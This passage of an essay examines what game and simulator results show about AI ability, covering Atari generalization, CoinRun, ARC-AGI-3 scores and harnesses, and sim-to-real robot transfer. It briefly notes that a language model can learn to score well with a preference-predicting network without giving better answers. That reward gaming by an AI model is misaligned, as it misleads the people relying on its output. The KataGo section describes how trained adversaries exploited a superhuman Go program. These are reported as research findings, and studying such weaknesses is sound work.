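In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on ordinary *Breakout* with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, then changed the layout and tested them without further practice. With the paddle raised a few pixels, agents working from images averaged 0.6 points per game, and those that also received object positions averaged 11.1. The group's own system, which learns rules of cause and effect and plans with them, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 in the ordinary game. With a wall in the middle of the screen, it scored 35.2, compared with 9.6 for A3C working from images.

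This experiment did not compare the two systems on equal terms, though people often cite it as proof that game-playing agents understand nothing. The researchers worked for Vicarious, which was developing the alternative to A3C. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, and did not report its score on the unaltered game, so readers cannot tell how much skill it lost when the game was altered.

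Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested fully trained agents on Atari games they had made *easier*, so that a worse score could not be due to extra difficulty. In *Pong*, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents use that paddle's position to judge where the ball is. If the paddle stays still while the ball approaches the agent, the agent plays worse, although a person would hardly be affected.

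The group also had more than 120 people each practice one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for a scored period and then play a modified version. People improved on 13 of the 15. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half their performance on 10. Blüml and colleagues chose games on which they expected agents to fail and people to cope, so these counts exaggerate the typical difference. Over a wider set of about thirty variations, the IMPALA agents' scores fell sharply but still averaged above the expert human score.

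Both experiments tested agents that had only seen one version of a game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI asked how many versions an agent has to see before it can handle a new one. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and wrote a program that could generate practically endless levels. They trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same length of time, then tested them on levels they had never seen.

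| Levels used in training | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

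With 100 training levels, both agents were almost perfect on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. A test that used only the training levels would have ranked the agent trained on 100 levels above the one trained on an unlimited supply, even though the second was a much better player. But with 4,000 training levels, the deeper network had nearly closed the gap between its performance on training levels and new ones. The narrowness was therefore partly a result of how researchers had trained their agents, and more variety and better networks could reduce it. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the experiment shows that agents learned CoinRun in general but doesn't show whether they could play other games.

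*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The group also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari. The agents got steadily further through the sequence, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Cobbe and colleagues call the earlier gains an "illusion of meaningful progress". Atari scores can mislead in the same way, because most of the games present nearly the same situations every time.

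### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play might protect Go programs from this kind of weakness, because a program that plays itself millions of times faces an opponent trained to exploit its mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it practiced against early, weak versions before stronger ones.

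The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked mainly when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and captured it. The new adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

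The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it exploited a single weakness in KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. This made the program harder to beat, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring attack. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After another round of defensive training, a different adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined over 65,000 continuations per move. A human player could easily deal with all of these attacks.

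Brooks's warning about performance and competence applies to KataGo. We would assume that a person who beat Go champions could notice when a large group was about to be captured. KataGo beat champions but could not do this reliably. Go players could still rely on it as a strong opponent or to analyze normal games, but it was unsuitable for anyone who needed a system that never failed badly.

### Why AlphaZero's skill survived contact with people

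AlphaGo faced no sim-to-real gap. It trained in simulation and lost no strength when it played Lee Sedol in a Seoul hotel, because the simulator used the same rules as the match. As Schlangen noted, the simulator of Go is Go. Lee could still play moves that were rare in AlphaGo's training, but AlphaGo could use the exact rules to work out what would follow.

KataGo lost to the ring attack inside the simulator, under the rules it had trained on, because self-play had not covered those positions well enough. The early-passing trick comes closer to a mismatch between simulator and world. It relied on a scoring system for computer Go under which a few hopeless stones can spoil a player's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. AlphaStar lost to MaNa after a change in what the agent could see, so even in a game the interface can differ between training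 and the test that matters.

Most of what people do has no rulebook like that of Go. Understanding AI argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. A programmer can write down the rules of Go in an afternoon, but simulating a kitchen requires finding out how eggs break and how wet plates slide. AlphaZero's success is therefore weak evidence that agents trained in simulated kitchens will succeed in real ones.

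### What carried over

The methods used to master games also worked on other problems, even though the trained players were useless outside their games. AlphaZero's main idea was to combine search with a network that learns from the results of its own attempts, and researchers applied it to other problems with exact rules. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) as a game in which each move adds a step to the procedure and shorter procedures score better. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a way to use 47 multiplications where the best known method had used 49. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar method to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

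These problems share the property that made Go suitable, in that formal rules determine success. In mathematics, a proof checker applies those rules, and a proof that passes is valid without any further test in the world.

Developers also applied reinforcement learning methods from games to problems without exact rules. OpenAI used one algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to train OpenAI Five, the CoinRun agents, a robot hand and language models. For language models, the company replaced the game score with a second network that predicted which answers people would prefer. These predictions are much less reliable than a game score, because a model can learn to score well with the second network without giving better answers. More recently, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result.

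It is hard to say how much of this progress depended on games. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested its method on simulated robots as well as Atari, and the method might have been developed without Atari. But games let researchers run many trials easily and measure the results with a clear score while they worked out how to make such training stable. Samuel's checkers program had already shown that a method could be used far more widely than the game-playing program it produced.

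### Which of the three claims the games supported

The claim that a score measures a real skill held up reasonably well, provided the skill is described narrowly. AlphaGo was good at Go, and OpenAI Five was good at a restricted form of Dota 2. Atari scores were the weakest evidence, since an agent playing Pong might have learned to track the ball or to watch the other paddle, and its score in the original game could not show which.

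How well a score predicted performance in a new setting depended on how much that setting differed from the original. Self-play results predicted success against human Go players because the game stayed the same, and OpenAI Five's results largely held up against the public. High Atari scores often failed to predict scores on slightly altered Atari games, and an office or a street differs from a game far more than those altered games differed from the originals.

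The games were a poor guide to how far away AGI was. After each victory, researchers moved to a harder game, from chess to Go and then to StarCraft and Dota 2. Yet the systems that now come closest to general intelligence grew out of language models, which learned mainly by predicting text. OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, in May 2020, two months after DeepMind announced Agent57. GPT-3 had not mastered any game on the list, so a forecaster who measured progress by games would have had little reason to notice it. Kenny reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, won NetHack in 2026, but its broad ability came before its success at the game.

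The series did give some useful warning. Experts who expected computers to need another decade to master Go had underestimated what learning combined with search could do, and developers later used reinforcement learning to make language models much better at reasoning. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have concluded from AlphaGo that problems with exact rules and plenty of opportunity for practice would be solved sooner than experts thought. That would have been a good prediction about mathematics, without requiring a view on how far away AGI was.

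## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games. A system encounters each game for the first time during the test and gets no explanation of the rules, the controls or how to win. AlphaGo, by contrast, had the exact rules of Go and could practice for millions of games.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had previously run contests on two sets of static puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says the foundation moved on because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After training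 on millions of these puzzles, the model will find few in the test that are really new to it.

The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning colors, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

### How the games work

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use up to five keys, press an undo key and click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, space and simple physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and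 teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers also tried to make the games differ from one another. They judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. To rule out luck, they accepted a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with opening levels.

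Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it sends to the companies' servers at a small risk of leaks. It keeps the other 55 for its annual competition, where entries run without internet access. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so training a model on copies of the public games helps less than it did with the older puzzles.

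The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but a game could meet its standard even if more than half the testers failed it. The foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco, had ten people try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it.

### How the foundation calculates the score

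The score depends on how many actions a system needs, because Chollet's theory treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Only actions in the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. For each level, the score S compares the system's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40. Then h/a is 0.5, and the system scores 0.5², or 25%, for the level. Without the square it would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. The limit of 1.15 prevents one clever shortcut from dominating the average. (The paper gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but the printed formula squares the limit as well, which would allow 132%.)

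Later levels carry more weight. In the paper's example, a five-level game has weights from 1 to 5. A system gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47%, if it matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 25% on the fourth and fails the fifth. The final score is the average over all games.

This formula can make a system look further from human performance than it is. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, and a model that completed every level in every game just within that limit would score only 4%. A score near zero therefore doesn't show how much of the games a system has understood.

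The baseline is also demanding because it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical player who completed the level, which is much better than typical players overall.

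### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any commercial model, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, both below Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores then rose quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI built for its own models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest standard-harness results, which the foundation released on December 4. The table compares the two harnesses on the semi-private games.

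| Model | Date of listing, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness. The listed scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter results, so the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter result too. Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at 99.09% on November 10.

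The benchmark no longer separates the best models from one another when they use an adapter, but it still separates them from cheaper or less advanced ones. In September and October, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%. These models scored between 61% and 78% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so models that were moderately good at working out a rule from examples could still be poor at finding one through play.

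ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run with the adapter and maximum reasoning in which the model scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, which it could hardly have done by trying moves at random until something worked.

The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept when playing with the standard harness suggest how it succeeded. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to list where things were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. The model selected these details itself, having received only a grid of colored cells.

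The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score does not reflect this difference because it measures efficiency only in actions. LEAP's definition of AGI allows at most five times the human cost, so it would exclude a system this expensive at ordinary work.

### What the harness changes

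Scores from two harnesses differed by 37 percentage points, which raises the question of what the score measures. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had finished the commercial game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

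The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record has room for at most 42 pictures. The baseline for some levels is about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarizes the record when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing the low score to the settings rather than the model, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

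The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted these settings because OpenAI had made them available to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He asked only that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results with both harnesses. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down.

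The adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness erases a model's memory of its thinking after each move, so it tests whether the model can compensate by keeping good notes. This is a real skill, and the results suggest that Claude Fable 5.2 is better at it than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a different skill from learning a new game.

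Other harnesses provide more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write programs to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that results from a harness built around a few known games are little evidence of how a system will perform on unfamiliar ones, and kept such systems off its official leaderboard.

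In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues took this approach further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan moves. The team ran the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, reran any that scored below 80% with Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result, which gave a score of 99%. People supplied the strategy of working like a physicist, so the score partly measures their ideas. But it also shows that models that did poorly with the official harness could play the public games well when given a better way to organize their work.

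TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that much of the apparent progress came from the change of harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the first result used the adapter. TNW adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". It scored 34 points less with the standard harness and maximum effort.

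TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, even though its games were easier than the ones GPT-6 Astra nearly perfected with the same kind of help. The highest scores required memory, but memory wasn't enough for the older model to pass most of the test.

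The Decoder's report on OpenAI's settings contains a similar mistake. It put OpenAI ahead by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's result came from the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Claude Opus 5 on the harder, hidden ones.

The competition tests whether leaks explain the high scores. Entries run offline on limited hardware and are scored on the 55 games that the organizers never send to AI companies. The research group Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. The entry ran a freely available language model that Frieder had compressed to fit on the card. The agent tried a few actions at a time, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed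 and which ideas it had ruled out. Frieder did not train the agent on the test games.

Before the full release, the foundation held a smaller contest in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games. The winning entry scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried many of them in the hope of finding a solution by chance. Frieder's 2026 agent worked very differently, forming explicit ideas about the rules and testing them, though the two scores are not directly comparable because the games were different. But because Frieder designed the agent for ARC-AGI-3, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than that of a commercial model with ordinary memory settings.

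### Other tests of unfamiliar games

In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius and colleagues called failure on unseen games almost certain. Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, helped write the 2011 proposal for testing agents on randomly drawn games and later helped implement a version of it for language models.

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) is a benchmark of simple arcade games. Its designers can create new games and levels quickly by writing short descriptions of the rules. A model sees each scene as an arrangement of text characters and has to choose moves without any training on the game. The benchmark records the overall score and how many of the model's steps have any effect, which helps distinguish poor plans from useless actions such as walking into a wall. Models in 2025 often lost track of where things were and made basic planning errors. Better prompts helped a little, but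 the benchmark remained far from solved.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying and colleagues (2026) object to both invented puzzles and fixed collections. They propose judging AI on the games that people make for one another and comparing it with human players who have had the same amount of experience. They used language models, with people checking the results, to make simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the game shop Steam, then tested seven leading models on short periods of play. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games, and they had particular trouble when a game required memory, planning or working out how its world behaved.

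These benchmarks cover things that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Many popular games depend on timing and on making sense of a crowded screen, but the ARC Prize designers removed both difficulties to test reasoning. However, the published results predate the rapid improvement of mid-2026. AI GameStore appeared in early 2026, when the best models were also scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Its results show what those models could not do, but are little guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform.

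*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI Testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes a more radical test, in which the rules of a game change during play and the agent has no warning, no earlier data and no model of the new rules. In poker, for example, a player might discover halfway through a hand that low cards now beat high ones. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where someone knows the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can put odds on what might happen. Ordinary poker involves risk, because the deck always has the same 52 cards.

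ARC-AGI-3 only partly tests whether an agent can adapt to changing rules. The agent starts without knowing the rules, and later levels add more, but the design does not require a rule it has already learned to stop working. An agent can usually keep relying on a mechanic once it understands it, whereas someone running a business or raising a child can't count on what they have learned continuing to work.

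### Which predictions failed, and which objection remains

If Togelius and colleagues' statement covers small turn-based puzzle games, models from three companies disproved it within the year by scoring above 97% on games meant to be unlike any others. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include commercial video games with fast action and detailed graphics, so its results can't show whether the statement is true of those.

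The ARC Prize Foundation was also wrong to expect that even models that could finish a game would need many more actions than a person. Systems that searched blindly did, but the best language models either misunderstood a game and got stuck, or understood it and played about as efficiently as people do.

The paper that introduced the benchmark had also argued that AI models' reasoning is tied to what they know about a subject, and that they automate tasks well only where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. The games were supposed to require almost no knowledge, so the later results count against that view. A possible defense is that companies may have trained their models on many similar games, though outsiders can't examine the training data to find out. Such practice probably helped somewhat, but it would have had to prepare the models for mechanics that the public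 games do not contain.

ARC-AGI-3 also weakens Brooks's and Roitblat's argument that people do the difficult part before a simulated test begins. In these games the model has to find the objects, rules and goal itself. GPT-6 Astra's own shorthand is the kind of description that Brooks accused programmers of supplying.

Brooks could reply that the designers had still removed most of the real world's mess. The model receives an exact grid, without glare, noise or objects blocking the view. It starts with the information that a solution exists and that the aim is to win. ARC Prize says much the same about its own benchmark, writing that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

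Determinism makes learning much easier. If pushing a block opens a door, the same push in the same situation will always open it, so one trial can establish a rule. A doctor who gives a patient a drug and sees an improvement learns much less, because the patient might have recovered anyway. It also helps that the game shows when a level is complete. In most jobs, nobody announces that the work is finished, and people can disagree about whether it was worth doing. Mistakes also do little harm, since a player can undo a move or restart a level and lose only a few actions.

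The results can still support a fairly strong claim about games of this kind. If the 55 semi-private games were a random sample of everything the foundation's designers might produce, the inequality used earlier for randomly drawn games would put GPT-6 Astra's true average above 81%, with 95% confidence. The designers did not choose the games at random, so this figure is only a rough guide. However many such games the model played, its scores would not show how it handles a setting where the same action can have different results.

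Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees signs of a wider ability in the AI proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which it said drew on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. GPT-6 Astra saturated the benchmark and also helped with the Navier–Stokes proof. But new models improved at many things in 2026, so this is weak evidence that success at the games predicts success at research. Mathematics, like the games, also has exact rules and a definite test of success.

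The benchmark was a poor measure of the distance to AGI. In March, a score of 0.5% appeared to show that models were nowhere near human performance, but by September one of them had passed it. The low scores were partly due to the harness and a scoring formula that gives little credit for slow solutions. Even a perfect measurement would not have shown how fast the next models would improve.

The foundation says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and that the gap is a moving target. It chooses each new test because current systems fail at it, so the number of versions solved can't show how many are left. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

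## Robots trained in simulation: walking and handling objects

Robots offer a direct test of whether skill in a simulator predicts skill outside it, because engineers can run the same policy in both places and count the successes. In ARC-AGI-3 the same action always has the same result and a player can undo mistakes, but a robot's foot may grip the floor on one step and slip on the next, and the robot can't undo dropping a glass. Walking has carried over well from simulation, while handling objects carried over badly for years, and the better results of 2026 come with conditions.

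### How a policy gets from a simulator to a machine

Engineers build a digital copy of the robot inside a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. The policy, a neural network that controls the robot, receives simulated sensor readings and chooses a movement for each motor. The engine calculates the result, and a formula converts it into a reward. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's robot hand this way in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. The policy earned points for bringing the cube closer to a target position and five more for reaching it, and it lost 20 for dropping the cube. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network after each batch of attempts. Many copies of the simulation run at once, so a policy can gather years of experience in hours.

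The engineers then load the trained network onto the real robot and connect it to the sensors and motors. If the network works without further training, they call the transfer "zero-shot".

A real robot never behaves exactly like its simulated copy. When OpenAI's team sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, the joints moved visibly differently, even though neither hand was touching anything. Contact adds more errors. The team's physics engine let solid objects sink slightly into one another under pressure, which only approximates a rubber fingertip pressing on plastic. Friction changes with wear, dust and moisture. Real motors respond after a delay, and slack in the mechanism can leave a joint still for a moment when its motor reverses. Sensors are also imprecise, and those inside the team's modified cube were off by about six degrees on average. Soft objects are even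 harder to simulate, because the simulator has to calculate the changing shape of a whole towel instead of the position of one solid block.

### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma, a result that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far apart a policy's simulated and real performance can be. It uses three quantities:

- e is the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, measured in total variation. If e is 0.01, the simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point about the chance of any event at the next step.
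- R is the highest reward available at each step, and the lowest is 0.
- g is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead counts g^t times as much as one now.

A policy's value is the total discounted reward it can expect, which is at most R/(1 − g). For any fixed policy, the lemma says:

|real value − simulated value| ≤ g × e × R / (1 − g)²

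The proof adds up the reward that the simulator's errors could lose. At each step, the simulator assigns at most a share e of the probability to the wrong states. A wrong state can lose at most all the reward the policy would have collected from then on, which is R/(1 − g). This loss is multiplied by g because it starts one step later. The same error can happen at every step, and adding up the discounted steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − g).

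Suppose g is 0.99 and R is 1, so the highest possible value is 100. If e is 0.001, the lemma allows a difference of 9.9. If e is 0.01, it allows 99, so a policy that scores 100 in the simulator might score 1 in reality. The guarantee is therefore practically useless even for a simulator that is never more than one percentage point off.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof overstates the possible loss, because it keeps adding losses for policies that have already diverged from the simulation. The exact limit is 9.0 for the smaller error and 49.7 for the larger, and the paper constructs a case that reaches it. In a robot version of that case, the robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can never get up. Its simulated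 value is 100 and its real value is about 50.

This is a worst case because the fall is permanent. If the robot had a 10% chance of getting up at each step, its real value would be about 92, and the same simulator error would make a difference of 8 points instead of 50. Walking is closer to this second case. When a foot slips, the sensors detect it within a fraction of a second and the policy can put the next foot somewhere else. The policy can do this without having predicted that particular slip, as long as it was trained to recover from similar ones.

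The worst case also assumes that the simulator is equally wrong everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy encounters. A simulator can therefore be very inaccurate for a robot overturned in a ditch without making much difference to one that stays on the pavement.

### Walking

In March 2025, Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, described how it had taught one to walk. A digital copy of the robot made millions of attempts, producing what Figure called years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours. Figure said the policy then worked on the physical robot "with no tweaks or changes" (Timothy B. Lee, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Understanding AI, 2026). Skild, which develops software to control many kinds of robot, trained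 a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years. The policy could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half.

Developers get this kind of robustness partly through domain randomization, which means randomly varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that reality looks like one more variation. For walking, companies simulate thousands of terrains. The policy can't rely on a particular floor, so it has to learn responses that work on many surfaces.

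Company demonstrations show that walking learned in simulation can transfer to real robots, but not how often the robots fall. The method's wide adoption is better evidence of its reliability. Understanding AI reports that practically every company making a humanoid now teaches it to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, which they would be unlikely to do if the real robots fell often. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that one of these companies, Unitree, had a humanoid walk through snow at −47°C for several hours.

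Rivière and Denain add that moving around leaves more room for error than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's project tested whether domain randomization could also work for a task that leaves little room for error. The robot had a humanlike hand with 20 motor-driven joints. Ordinary software computed the solution to the Rubik's Cube, and the policy only had to carry out each step, either turning the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

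The team automated the randomization. Training began with one simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand. The program widened a property's range when the policy did well at the edge of it and narrowed the range when the policy did badly there. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (the real figure is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed over four times as much as the lightest.

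Randomization mattered most for vision. A separate network, trained only on simulated images, estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. Randomization raised its orientation error in simulation from 4 to 6.5 degrees but cut its error in reality from 129 to 7.8 degrees.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested control policies in simulation and on a real robot hand, using the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions. They scored each policy by the average number of targets the hand reached in a row, up to 50, over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

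| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier policy, as originally tested | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy after changes to the robot and simulator | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, randomization ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic randomization, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic randomization, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

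In simulation, the policy trained with manually set ranges scored higher than the one trained with automatic randomization for the same time, but the automatic version did five times as well on the real robot hand. The simulated test used the manually set ranges, so it tested the first policy on conditions it had trained on. CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels looked perfect on those levels for much the same reason. Across all seven policies that the team ran on the updated robot, the rank correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.75. The simulator therefore predicted the overall order fairly well, but not how well any policy would do on the real robot, and ten real trials are too few to settle the exact order.

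The team tested the hand on a scramble that required 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically as hard as solving it. The best policy got at least halfway in six trials out of ten and completed the sequence in two. Getting halfway is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns, and almost every cube needs fewer than 26. These results depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

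The hand was more reliable at individual movements than its 20% success rate suggests. If each of the 43 movements had the same independent chance of success, the hand would need a chance of about 96% per movement to complete the sequence one time in five. To complete it nine times in ten, it would need 99.8%. Dropping the cube ended the trial, much as Lobel and Parr's robot never gets up after a fall.

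The hand also used feedback. When it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and tried again, and it could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove or while researchers poked the cube with a toy giraffe. It also adapted to the cube. In simulated tests, its first flip took longest, and later flips were about 1.6 seconds faster. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down again. Feedback alone therefore can't explain the difference between walking and handling a cube. A hand has many more contacts to manage and often can't recover from a mistake.

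### Floors and hammers

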